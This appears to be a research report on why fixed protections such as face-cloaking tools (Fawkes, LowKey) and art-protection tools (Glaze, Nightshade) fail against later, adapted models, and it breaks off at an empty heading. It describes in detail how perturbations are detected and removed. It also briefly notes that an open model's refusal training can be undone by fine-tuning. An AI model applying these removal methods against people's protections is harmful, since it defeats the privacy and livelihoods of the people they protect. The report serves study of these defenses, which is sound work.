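# Defenses that must hold against future, more capable AI models: the second-mover problem

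## What does it mean for a defense to move first?

A fixed defense is a protective measure that nobody can change once it is public. Machine learning has many examples. A person may alter a photograph before posting it to keep face-recognition software from learning the face. A company may train a language model to refuse certain requests and then publish the model for anyone to download. Engineers may settle on a reward signal before they train a system that turns out more capable than they expected. Each of these measures has to work against methods and models that its maker has never seen. The other side is called the second mover because it chooses its method after the maker has publicly committed to one.

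A posted photograph is the plainest case. Suppose a woman posts a portrait of herself, and a company that scrapes the web (copies its pages automatically and in bulk) stores the file. She can delete her post and protect her next portrait with a better alteration, but she can never change the company's copy, and the company can train a new model on it every year. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such protections, traces what may happen to one portrait. A recognition service links the face to a name, a scraper adds the picture to a training collection, and a generative model places the person in scenes that never took place. The owner controls the picture only until its release, after which the other side works, in the survey's words, "with the asset in hand and unlimited attempts".

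Throughout this report, the protector is the party that commits to a defense, and the attacker is any party that tries to defeat it, whatever its motives. A stalker, a police force and a curious researcher can all be attackers of the same protected photograph.

### Perturbations, surrogates and transfer

An image model is in effect a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which training sets by correcting the model's errors on many examples. Anyone who has the weights can also compute, for each pixel, whether a slight change would raise or lower the model's error. By repeatedly making small changes that raise the error, with a cap ε on how far any pixel may move, they can produce a picture that looks unchanged to people but that the model gets wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call this kind of gradient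 search the most widely adopted way to make an adversarial example. In the glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give a standard definition of an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use.

The added pattern is called the perturbation. A protective perturbation uses the same mathematics to protect the picture's owner. In the face-recognition case, the altered pictures enter the attacker's training data, which makes the method a form of data poisoning. The owner hopes that the model will associate her name with faint features that only the altered pictures contain, and will then fail to recognize her in an ordinary picture from a security camera.

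Large face-recognition systems typically rely on a feature extractor, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers so that two pictures of the same face get similar lists. To identify a stranger, the system finds the stored picture whose numbers are closest to those of the stranger's picture. This design favors the company as the second mover, because it can switch to a new extractor and recompute the numbers for every old picture without collecting any new ones.

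The woman does not know which extractor the company uses now or which one it will use later. She (or the tool she downloads) therefore computes the perturbation against a surrogate, a known model that stands in for the unknown one, and relies on transfer, which means that the perturbation also works on models it was not computed against. Transfer between models of the same period can be very strong. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows an experiment in which a fifth image classifier was only 0 to 6 percent accurate on pictures computed against four others. One common explanation is that models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories. This is a reason to expect transfer among similar models, but there is much less reason to expect it when the architecture or training method changes.

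Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to a particular task. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and therefore fine-tune. Its developer may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it again, which Vassilev and colleagues list as "fine-tuning circumvention". As with the scraped portrait, the copy is on someone else's disk and its maker no longer controls it.

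### The static game and the dynamic game

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) model the portrait problem as two games. They follow the poisoning literature in calling the user the attacker and the company the defender, though they note that the company is the one trying to breach the user's privacy. In the terms defined above, the user is the protector and the company, or model trainer, is the attacker.

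The static game has one round:

1. The protector takes pictures X with their correct labels Y, perturbs the pictures to get X_adv, and hands over (X_adv, Y).
2. The trainer fits a model f to that data.
3. A fresh, unaltered picture x of the protector arrives, and f names somebody.

The protector wins if f misidentifies the person and an oracle, standing in for a human viewer, accepts X_adv as close to X. Most tests of protective tools follow roughly this setup. A researcher perturbs the pictures, trains a model available at the time, and reports how often the model fails.

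The dynamic game has rounds i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each round, the protector perturbs some new pictures and the trainer adds them to all the pictures from earlier rounds. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, and the pictures may change as people age. Aging helps the protector little, though, because a model that has learned a face at twenty can still recognize it at thirty.

The trainer has a simple way to win. Suppose that in round i it discovers a training method that withstands the perturbations from some earlier round j. It then trains only on the pictures it had collected up to round j, so the protector's newer perturbations have no effect, however good they are. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that no arms race can develop here. An arms race requires each side to be able to respond to the other's last move, but this protector can change only the pictures she has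 not yet posted.

The conclusion assumes that a method able to withstand the old perturbations will appear while the old pictures still resemble the person. The rules of the game do not guarantee this, and if no such method ever appeared, the protector would keep winning every round. Only experiments can show whether progress in machine learning produces such methods. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two face-protection tools, models that appeared within a year could withstand the perturbations.

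### One perturbation against every later model

Zhang and colleagues are optimistic about protective perturbations in the long run. Their reason is that every model trained by gradients has shown the same blind spot, and a decade of new architectures has not removed it. For almost any picture and any given model, some faint perturbation makes that model fail, so each new class of systems "renews the opportunity". They may well be right about this. But it is a different claim from the one that the woman with the scraped portrait needs, and the difference lies in the order of two phrases:

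- For every model f there is a perturbation δ such that f fails on x + δ.
- There is a perturbation δ such that every model f fails on x + δ.

Even if every model can be fooled by some perturbation δ, it does not follow that one δ fools every model. Someone who posts a new picture in 2030 can compute δ against the models of 2030, but a portrait already in the company's archive needs its existing δ to work against every later model. The trainer has an easier task, because it needs only one model that copes with that particular δ, and that model may still be vulnerable to new perturbations computed against it.

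Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, give the second statement a mathematical form. Their game concerns inputs at test time, while the portrait enters through training, but the order of moves is the same. A generator g produces the perturbed pictures, within the limit ε and with some random input z. A classifier f comes from a class F of possible models. The loss ℓ is high when f is wrong. The value of the game is

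max over g, min over f in F, of E[ ℓ( f(g(x, y, z)), y ) ].

The formula is read from the outside in, so the perturbing side chooses g first and then faces the best model f in the class. If the two operations were reversed, the perturbing side could choose g in response to a known f, and the value would be at least as high. Moving first can therefore hurt the perturbing side and can never help it.

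Under some conditions, moving first is no disadvantage. Bose and colleagues prove that the two orders give the same value if the loss and the distance measure are convex, g may be any measurable function that respects the limit, and the class F is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two models in the class is also in the class. Linear classifiers with fixed features form a convex class. Against simple linear classifiers, the generator's best strategy is to push the average of each category toward the dividing line, which harms every classifier in the class because they depend mostly on those averages. So a perturbation that works on a whole class of models can exist if the class is narrow and the protector knows which class it is. Neural networks of a fixed design do not form a convex class, although Bose and colleagues argue that they come close.

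The other class that qualifies is the class of all functions. Against unlimited models, the best generator leaves the true label as uncertain as possible given the perturbed picture. A protective perturbation can't do that, because the woman's friends must still recognize her. If they can, the information is still in the picture, and some function recovers it (their own eyesight computes one). An invisible perturbation can therefore work only against a restricted class of models, and the protector is betting that the attacker's future models will stay inside the class that her surrogates represent. Training is not guaranteed to find a function that recovers the label despite the perturbation. But published methods remain available, so the set of models the attacker can choose from only grows, and for a fixed δ the protector's worst case over that set can only stay the same or get worse.

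### When the model's owner commits first

Perturbations first became well known as a threat to models, and in that setting they have been very hard to stop. If nobody can build a classifier that resists small perturbations, why can a company handle perturbed portraits so easily?

The order of moves explains it. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input at test time, for instance by wearing patterned glasses in front of a camera whose recognition model is already running. The model's owner is the protector here and has committed to a set of weights, so the attacker moves second and can shape the pattern to those weights. With the portrait, the perturbation came first and the model afterwards. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make the same comparison with adversarial training, the standard method of hardening a model by training it on perturbed inputs. Ordinarily the model has to keep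 adjusting because the perturbations change in response to it, but the perturbation in a posted photograph is fixed.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on perturbations seldom stated who goes first and whether the game repeats. *SoK* (2024), a systematization of the field, credits them as among the first to describe a security game rather than an optimization problem, which has no turns. They argue that the model's owner has a significant advantage if the other side goes first. Any procedure for making bad inputs that does not depend on the owner's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, which the owner can sample and train on. Once the procedure depends on the model's weights, there is no fixed distribution to train on. Goodfellow agrees in his lecture that the model's owner usually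 wins if the fooling side goes first, and he calls the problem "extremely difficult" if the owner goes first. His example of the easy direction is the text CAPTCHA, where websites moved first by using distorted lettering to protect themselves from bots, and machines have been able to read it since 2013.

Moving first is difficult, and defenses that do it have a poor record. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for each of thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented every one. Nearly all of these defenses had already been tested against tailored attacks, but the tests were too weak. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new technique.

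Whether the two sides play repeatedly matters as much as who moves first. Gilmer and colleagues give email spam as an example of a repeated game. They borrow a distinction between reactive defenses, which the owner can adapt to current attacks, and proactive defenses, which must anticipate attacks. A spam filter can be reactive because its owner can keep updating it, but the protection on a portrait must be proactive because the owner can't change it once the portrait has been scraped.

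### Attackers who adapt and attackers who wait

A second mover can exploit its position in two ways. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense has been completely specified, limited only by the stated threat model. A waiting attacker knows nothing about the defense and applies later, better models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this attacker "oblivious".

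A model trainer needs information to adapt to a defense, and protective tools tend to reveal it. If a tool is available to the general public, the trainer can also run it on its own pictures and study as many before-and-after pairs as it likes. The protector, by contrast, cannot inspect the trainer's model and will probably never learn whether her perturbation worked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness, different for each user, might prevent the trainer from adapting this way, because a model that learned to resist one user's perturbations would not then resist another's. They know of no tool that achieves this and leave the design as an open problem, adding that it would not help against an attacker who waits.

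The waiting attacker may not even intend to defeat the defense. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, point out that the "attacker" of a protected image can be an ordinary user with off-the-shelf editing software. If that software runs on a different model from the protector's surrogate, the protection may fail without anyone trying to break it. Secrecy doesn't help in this case, and neither does obscurity (the hope that a tool with few users will attract no countermeasures).

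A protector could instead try to anticipate the attack. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) describes an attempt that included a known denoising model in every step of computing the perturbation. The denoiser still removed the perturbation, even though the protector had been able to design against it. Vassilev and colleagues hold that a defense is only as good as its performance against unforeseen attacks. For a fixed defense, those include any attack invented while it is in use.

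The risk to a fixed defense adds up quickly over the years. Suppose, for illustration, that each year's new methods break it with probability 0.2, independently of earlier years. It survives one year with probability 0.8 and ten years with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. For an even chance of lasting ten years, the yearly risk would have to fall to just under 7 percent. These ten-year figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If half of all defenses were unbreakable and the other half broke with probability 0.4 a year, one defense in five would still be lost in the first year, but about half would remain after ten years. A defense's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that it will last, unless we know whether durable defenses of its kind exist.

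### Three questions to ask of any defense

*Can the protector change the defense after release?* A mail provider can retrain its spam filter overnight, and a company that runs a language model on its own servers can also add a new safeguard. But the owner of a photograph can't change the protection on a copy that has already been scraped, and a developer who has published a model's weights can release a better version but can't recall the old one.

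*Can the attacker test the defense in private?* Someone with an archive of photographs or downloaded model weights can try many attacks unnoticed, and only one has to work. If the model runs on a company's servers, the attacker has to send every attempt to the company, which can log or limit the attempts or close the account.

Defenses differ in whether one break undoes their past protection. When a spam filter fails, new spam gets through, but the messages it already blocked stay blocked. A perturbation added to a picture has to keep working for as long as the picture is worth recognizing. Fawkes, one of the two tools that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues examined, had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. A method that defeats its perturbations immediately works on every picture its users had already posted, with no extra work for the attacker.

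## Why did altered photographs stop fooling face recognition?

Computer scientists at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a program that alters face photos to protect people from facial recognition, in the summer of 2020. Its developers reported nearly 100 percent success against systems from Amazon, Microsoft and other companies, according to the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*. LowKey, a similar tool from the University of Maryland and the US Naval Academy, followed in January 2021, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues defeated both tools later that year.

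### How the two tools alter a photograph

A recognition service compares each new picture x with its gallery, the stored pictures whose names it knows. With g as the feature extractor, the matching rule is:

name(x) = y_j, where j minimizes ‖ g(x) − g(x_j) ‖ over all stored pictures x_j.

Here y_j is the name attached to picture x_j, and the double bars mean the distance between two lists of numbers. Suppose ordinary photos of one woman lie about 0.4 apart and the most similar stranger lies 1.0 away from her, so the system names her correctly. If a tool moves all her stored photos to a distance of 1.5 from her ordinary ones, the stranger becomes the nearest match and the system returns the stranger's name.

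Fawkes does this by choosing a picture x_T of another person and pulling the user's photo x toward it in the surrogate's features:

minimize over δ: ‖ g(x + δ) − g(x_T) ‖, subject to D(x, x + δ) ≤ ρ.

D measures how different two pictures look to people, and ρ is the limit on that difference. In *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, Janssen and Carton (2021) list values of ρ from 0.002 at the weakest setting they used to 0.008 at "high".

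LowKey has no target person and pushes the photo's features as far as it can from where they started. Up to a scaling factor, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, choose the altered picture x′ to

maximize (1/2n) Σ_i [ ‖ f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(x′)) ‖² + ‖ f_i(A(x)) − f_i(A(G(x′))) ‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′).

The sum runs over n = 4 surrogate extractors f_i, because a perturbation that works on several models is more likely to work on an unknown one. A finds, straightens and crops the face, as real systems do. G blurs the altered picture so that the perturbation still works if the company smooths its images. LPIPS measures how different the two pictures look, and α sets how heavily the tool penalizes that difference.

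Making the changes less noticeable also weakens the protection. When Cherepanova and colleagues did so by raising α from 0.05 to 0.08, Amazon's Rekognition service listed the right person among its 50 closest matches for 17.2 percent of new photos, up from 2.4 percent.

At full strength, LowKey worked very well against commercial services. Rekognition correctly identified 93.7 percent of new photos when the gallery was unaltered, 77.5 percent when Fawkes had altered the person's gallery pictures, and 0.6 percent when LowKey had. The figures for Microsoft's Azure service were 90.5, 74.2 and 0.1 percent. Fawkes did much worse than its developers had reported, and Cherepanova and colleagues point out that the original commercial tests used a gallery of only 50 images. But in a test with full-size photos of ten people, Rekognition still had the right person among its top 50 matches in 32.5 percent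 of cases, even at LowKey's strongest setting.

### Training on the tool's own output

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran their main experiments on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. Each run protected one celebrity. The researchers put 70 percent of that person's pictures in the gallery, all altered by the tool, and kept the other 30 percent unaltered for testing. They did not alter anyone else's pictures. They repeated each experiment 20 times with a different protected person and averaged the error rates.

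The photo-altering tools worked against face recognition systems that used no countermeasures. WebFace, an ordinary feature extractor, misidentified protected people in 55 to 77 percent of the test photos, compared with 8 percent for unprotected people.

The obvious countermeasure is to train the face recognition model on altered photos, but the Fawkes team expected this to fail. In 2020, the chief executive of Clearview AI, a company with billions of scraped photos, suggested that it could use Fawkes to improve its own model. Fawkes team member Ben Zhao replied that such training "does not work against a poisoning attack" because the company would not know which of a person's photos had been altered.

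A company does not need to know that if it makes its own before-and-after pairs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran unaltered photos of 265 of the celebrities through the public tools, then fine-tuned WebFace to assign the same name to both versions of each photo. The training was short (500 steps of 32 pictures each) and did not require access to the tools' code. The error rate for protected people outside the 265 was no higher than for the average user. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a review of the work on ICLR Blogposts, puts the rate at 5 to 8 percent. The model had learned to ignore the kind of change the tools make, even on faces it had never seen altered.

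Altered photos are also easy to detect, although Emily Wenger, who co-led the Fawkes project, said in Built In Chicago's *UChicago Researchers Made a Photo-Editing Tool That Hides Your Identity* that a company like Clearview would have no way of knowing its data was tainted. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier on pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. Its precision and recall were both 99.8 percent, meaning that almost everything it flagged was altered and it missed almost no altered pictures. A detector trained only on Fawkes pictures also recognized LowKey pictures with 99.4 percent accuracy, although one trained on LowKey caught only 43.9 percent of Fawkes pictures.

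The test used equal numbers of altered and clean pictures, which inflates the precision. In an archive where one picture in a thousand is altered, about two-thirds of flagged pictures would be false alarms at the same error rates. Those false alarms hardly matter to a company that drops flagged pictures and keeps the rest, but they would matter a great deal if the police used such a detector to look for people trying to hide.

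### Waiting for a better model

A company can also wait and switch extractors later. To test this, the researchers ordered seven extractors by when everything needed to build them became public. Version 0.3 of Fawkes, the original release, substantially raised the error rate of only its surrogate, the extractor it was computed against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, used a newer surrogate and fooled it 100 percent of the time. It also worked against three older extractors, but it failed on MagFace, a recent face-recognition model, and on a fine-tuned version of CLIP, OpenAI's general model for matching images with text. LowKey fooled every conventional face extractor, including MagFace, and failed only on the fine-tuned CLIP.

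LowKey still gave a little protection against the CLIP model, which misidentified about 16 percent of LowKey users' test photos and 8 percent of ordinary ones. Building that model also took more than plain fine-tuning, which gave higher accuracy, above 95 percent, but lost most of CLIP's resistance to the perturbations. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones restored that resistance. A company that knew nothing about LowKey would have needed some other reason to prefer the averaged model, such as wanting better performance on distorted images in general.

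MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. So these results show that perturbations fail on models unlike their surrogates, which is not quite the same as showing that they become less effective after release. Fawkes 0.3 was tested against models that came out after it, but it had hardly worked on older models either.

An experiment outside face recognition isolates the effect of time better. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues took four classifiers that were state of the art in 2015, trained on ImageNet (a standard collection of labeled photos of objects). They computed perturbations that cut the classifiers' joint accuracy from 93 percent to zero, counting a prediction as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses. They then tested later models on the same perturbed pictures. The table gives some of the results, counting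 only the first guess.

| Model | Date | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | August 2016 | 77% | 11% |
| Dual Path Network-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SK-ResNeXt-50 | March 2019 | 79% | 29% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

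Accuracy on the perturbed pictures rose from 8 to 57 percent in five years, although nobody designed these models to resist the 2015 perturbations. The rise was uneven, and some models from 2019 and 2020 did worse than the best 2018 model. The perturbations still lowered the accuracy of the last model in the table by 26 points, but even a partial loss of effect can be enough to end a face's protection.

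### One good match is enough

Under the nearest-neighbor rule, the company needs only one stored picture whose features lie close to the person's real ones. If each altered picture had a 30 percent chance of landing close enough on some new extractor, independently of the others, someone with ten pictures online would stay hidden with probability 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. Real pictures of one person are not independent, but people with fewer pictures were still harder to identify in the LowKey tests. On full-size photos, Rekognition's success rate (counting the top 50 matches) fell from 32.5 to 11 percent when Cherepanova and colleagues cut the gallery from an average of 17 pictures per person to five.

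This is also why updating the tool does not help. Fawkes 1.0 alone fooled its target extractor every time. But when half of a person's pictures were altered with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0, that extractor's error rate was only 6 percent, because the older half was enough to identify the person.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered photo among a user's altered ones also sharply reduced the protection, and a friend can easily post one. The Fawkes developers had expected the tool to work as long as altered pictures outnumbered unaltered ones. The two groups probably disagreed because they had different kinds of systems in mind. A classifier trained on all of a person's pictures learns from the majority, whereas a nearest-neighbor search can rely on a single picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that the tools work better against a simple classifier placed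 on top of a fixed extractor, with error rates of at least 93 percent, but training on altered pictures removed the protection there as well.

A company might still hesitate to adopt a resistant model if it made more mistakes on ordinary customers' photos. It can instead run the more accurate model first and use the resistant one only when the best match is weak. This works because Fawkes and LowKey usually leave a person's stored features far from every real face, so a photo of a protected person has no close match. When the threshold for a weak match was set so that fewer than 2 percent of ordinary photos needed the second model, the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and kept most of the resistance.

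### Is an arms race really impossible?

In January 2021, Janssen and Carton trained Microsoft's Azure service on 70 photos of one of them, altered with Fawkes 0.3.1. Azure still identified him in all 31 test photos, even when the alterations used Fawkes's "high" setting. The alterations only lowered its average confidence from 96.6 to 79.3 percent. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the developers of Fawkes reported early in 2021 that Azure showed signs of training against the tool, and they promptly patched it. But the patch did not protect photos that users had already posted.

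Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also describe how cooperating users could evade the two-model system, and how the company could respond. One user could alter her photos to match another user's real features. A new photo of the second user would then produce a strong match under the first user's name, so the resistant model would never run. The company could respond by checking whether the matched photo had been altered and, if so, running the resistant model anyway. To evade that check, the photos the users had already posted would have needed to fool the detector too.

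So the claim that no arms race is possible is true of pictures already in an archive. Altered new pictures can still start one, but they protect a person only if the archive has no unaltered pictures of them, and it has some of most people. A company can match new pictures against only those posted before the first cloaking tools existed, and can keep doing so for many years. Clearview's chief executive, who had a stake in the question, made a similar point in 2020, saying it was "almost certainly too late" for a tool like Fawkes. Altered pictures have a real chance of protecting only people whose faces have not yet appeared online, provided that nobody posts an unaltered picture of them.

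ICLR Blogposts says the paper's reviewers were reluctant to treat this conclusion as final, and argues that a technical stopgap would be useful until the legislation that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues recommend is in place. A stopgap could help someone who needs to stay unrecognized for a few months, but not someone whose picture will be just as dangerous in five years.

Fawkes 1.0 took a small step toward secret randomness for each user. Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023) lists "additional randomness" from a randomized choice of models. Training face recognition on altered pictures still defeated it. A company that runs a public tool often enough can see the full range of its random choices.

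Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments have limits. They used tidy collections of celebrity photos (a second one, with 150 people, gave similar results) and protected only one person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier than it would be in practice. A small gallery probably also helps the company, because fewer strangers compete to be the nearest match. Two other choices favored the tools. The researchers counted only the closest match, although the police might accept a list of 50, and they aligned all the faces beforehand, so the perturbations never had to survive an unknown system's preparation of the image.

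### Face cloaking in 2025 and 2026

That preparation matters a lot. Deployed systems find the face, straighten it to a standard position and crop it, whereas in most research papers, researchers shrink the whole photo to the size the extractor expects. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, surveyed thirteen protection methods published between 2021 and 2026. Of those whose test code they could read, none published after 2021 aligned the faces. LowKey included alignment in its objective (the A in the formula above), but later work dropped the practice.

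Parlayıcı and colleagues then passed the same altered files through realistic preparation and tested them on three newer recognizers that no method had used as a surrogate. They measured the protection rate, which is how often a recognizer no longer matched the altered photo to the person's own unaltered one. It fell from 40.9 to 1.9 percent for a standard gradient method, and from 75.5 to 35.1 percent for a stronger method of their own. The standard method's fine patterns depend on exactly which points of the photo the resizing step samples, and a shift of half a pixel in the shrunken image lowered its protection rate by as much as 55.5 points on one recognizer. Commercial services showed a similar gap. On Face++, the protection rate was 72.0 percent in the usual kind of test but 13.1 percent under realistic preparation.

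Much of this loss is avoidable. When the researchers computed the perturbations through the alignment step, the two methods protected 47.3 and 83.9 percent of photos on the newer recognizers. Cloaking can therefore still fool recent models if the person making the perturbation knows roughly how those models work. These recognizers had not trained on the perturbations, though, so the figures apply to a company that has not adapted its recognizer to cloaking or waited for a newer one.

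*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best recent results. Its system, FaceCloak, takes one photo, generates about eight synthetic pictures of the same person and computes a single mask that the user can add to any later photo. Its average protection against six recognizers was 85 to 88 percent, depending on the surrogate model used to compute the mask. But the method is public, so a company can produce masks for thousands of faces and train a recognizer on them, which weakens the secrecy a personal mask seems to offer. Reusing one mask may also create a new weakness, because anyone who obtains the same photo with and without the mask can estimate the pattern on all the user's other photos.

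Some designers have recently tried to anticipate an attacker. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) describes a cloak trained against a simulated attacker that tries to restore the original face. This training makes the cloak more robust to the restoration methods tested in the paper, but a later method may not resemble the simulated one.

A change of architecture may be harder to anticipate. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) tests painted face patterns worn in front of the camera. They work very well against convolutional networks, the older design that scans an image with small filters, but give mixed results against the best vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. CLIP's image model and the last model in the ImageNet table are also transformers. Architecture may explain some of the difference, but these models were also trained differently from older ones, so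 it's hard to say how much.

### Does weak protection lead people to post more?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that cloaking tools can leave people worse off than using no tool. A tool that promises protection may persuade some privacy-conscious people to post photos they would otherwise have kept offline. Once the protection fails, the face recognition company has those photos. The researchers reasoned from incentives and did not measure whether users posted more.

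In the University of Chicago announcement, Fawkes co-leader Shawn Shan advised people with many photos already online to "release even more images of themselves, all cloaked", to raise the share that were cloaked. The LowKey tests support the opposite advice, and Cherepanova and colleagues suggest changing profile pictures less often. BGR reported that Fawkes had been downloaded more than 840,000 times by May 2022, when its developers last updated it, and that it was still available in early 2026. Anyone who followed Shan's advice in 2020 gave scrapers extra photos carrying an early version of the perturbation, and version 0.3 later failed on six of the seven extractors that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried.

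## Can protected artwork withstand newer image models?

A face recognition system needs only one good match, but someone imitating a painter has to reproduce brushwork, texture and color. Removing a perturbation without losing these details may therefore be harder for a painting than for a photo of a face. Several research groups offer tools that add such perturbations to art. People had downloaded the two most popular, Glaze and Nightshade, almost nine million times by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

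The tools are mainly meant to stop style mimicry, in which an imitator fine-tunes a text-to-image model on an artist's pictures, then prompts it for new subjects in the same style. One picture can be enough, as Kang, Park and colleagues note in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026).

### What each tool attacks

The open models that imitators usually fine-tune are latent diffusion models. An encoder E compresses a picture x into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z = E(x), and a decoder D turns latents back into pictures. In training, the developer mixes random noise n into the latent. A third part, the denoiser, receives the noisy latent z_t, the noise level t and a caption c, and estimates the noise. Training lowers the average error

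L(x) = average over n and t of ‖ n − n_θ(z_t, t, c) ‖²,

where n_θ is the denoiser's estimate. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes its estimate step by step, guided by the caption. Fine-tuning on an artist's work continues this training with her pictures.

Glaze, which comes from the Chicago lab that made Fawkes, targets the encoder. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how it works. Glaze picks the style of an artist whose work is in the public domain, neither very close to the user's style nor very far from it. It repaints the user's picture in that style behind the scenes, giving x_T, and then pulls the original toward the repainted version:

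minimize over δ: ‖ E(x + δ) − E(x_T) ‖, subject to a limit on visible change.

This is the Fawkes objective with a different style in place of a different person's face. Mist also targets the encoder, but can add a second term that raises the denoiser's error. Anti-DreamBooth targets only the denoiser and looks for the δ that maximizes L(x + δ). Its designers wanted to prevent fake pictures of real people, but Hönig, Rando and colleagues found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) that it also hinders style mimicry.

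Nightshade attacks the link between a concept and its images. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but to a model its features resemble those of a cat. Many concepts have few pictures even in very large training collections, so tens of altered pictures can change what a model draws when someone asks for a dog. The damage also affects related words such as "wolf" and "puppy".

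Perturbations of this kind leave a trace that an attacker can use. Encoding an unprotected picture and decoding it again gives back nearly the same picture, so D(E(x)) ≈ x. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, found that this fails for protected pictures, because their latents no longer describe them properly. An attacker can measure the mismatch without seeing the original and search for a latent that does reproduce the visible picture. Xu and colleagues' attack, which uses this principle, outperformed several earlier removal methods.

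### Imitation with ordinary software

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They protected 18 pictures by each artist, set every tool to its strongest protection and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image model, on the results. They then generated images for ten prompts and did the same with the unprotected originals. Five annotators compared each pair of images and chose the one that matched the artist's style better. In a separate study, annotators chose the image of higher quality. For one artist and one question, the measure was:

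success rate = (choices in favor of the image made from protected art) / (10 prompts × 5 annotators).

The rate is 50 percent if the protection no longer has any effect, because annotators cannot tell the two apart, and close to zero if it works very well.

Glaze did worse than its developers had reported even when nobody tried to defeat it. In the developers' study, imitations of protected art succeeded 6 percent of the time and imitations of unprotected art failed 4 percent of the time. An annotator has reason to prefer the image from protected art only in one of those cases, so annotators should have preferred it at most 10 percent of the time. Hönig and colleagues measured about 30 percent. They used a standard fine-tuning script that differed from the Glaze team's mainly in its software library, model and training settings, and artists can't control which script an imitator uses.

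The most effective attack was noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to the protected picture, then runs it through a model trained to enlarge and clean noisy pictures. The median success rate across artists was above 40 percent for each of the three tools, meaning that annotators still preferred imitations of unprotected art, but typically by less than six to four. The Glaze team had already tested a similar attack that used image compression instead of noise, and had reported that Glaze withstood it. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in the thirteen defenses they circumvented.

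An imitator can also try several methods and keep the best image. When Hönig and colleagues picked the best of four attacks for each prompt, the results for most artists were as good as imitations of their unprotected art. This comparison favors the attacker because the imitations of unprotected art got only one attempt per prompt, but a real imitator would also choose among attempts.

The annotators were online workers because most artists the researchers approached did not want to join a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools. Lay judgments are still relevant if the artist's customers are lay people. A larger uncertainty is how well the results for ten artists apply to others, since the protection varied widely even among these ten.

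All of these attacks used software that existed when the protections came out. The study therefore shows that the protections were weak from the start, but not how much weaker they became as image models improved.

### Learning the perturbation from the tool

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had defeated Fawkes by running it on their own pictures and training on the results. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, applied the same idea to art. They trained a network on pictures altered with the public tools so that, given a protected picture, it reconstructs only the perturbation. A measure of how much information the reconstruction contains then decides whether the picture is protected. If it is, the attacker subtracts the reconstructed perturbation:

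x_clean = x_protected − δ_reconstructed.

LightShed detected 99.98 percent of the Nightshade pictures and flagged no unaltered ones. A single network could recognize pictures from several tools.

Martin and colleagues examined why these perturbations are so easy to find. Glaze and Nightshade make changes that follow the content of the picture and concentrate along its dominant patterns, and a detector can learn this regularity. Using one tool after the other made the perturbation more detectable, so artists who apply both for extra safety may be making their pictures easier to identify.

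The same network that detects the perturbation in a picture can also remove it, so a company that wants the picture has no reason to discard it. If the company did discard every flagged picture, detection alone could benefit the artist, because the company's model would never learn her style.

### Asking newer models to remove the noise

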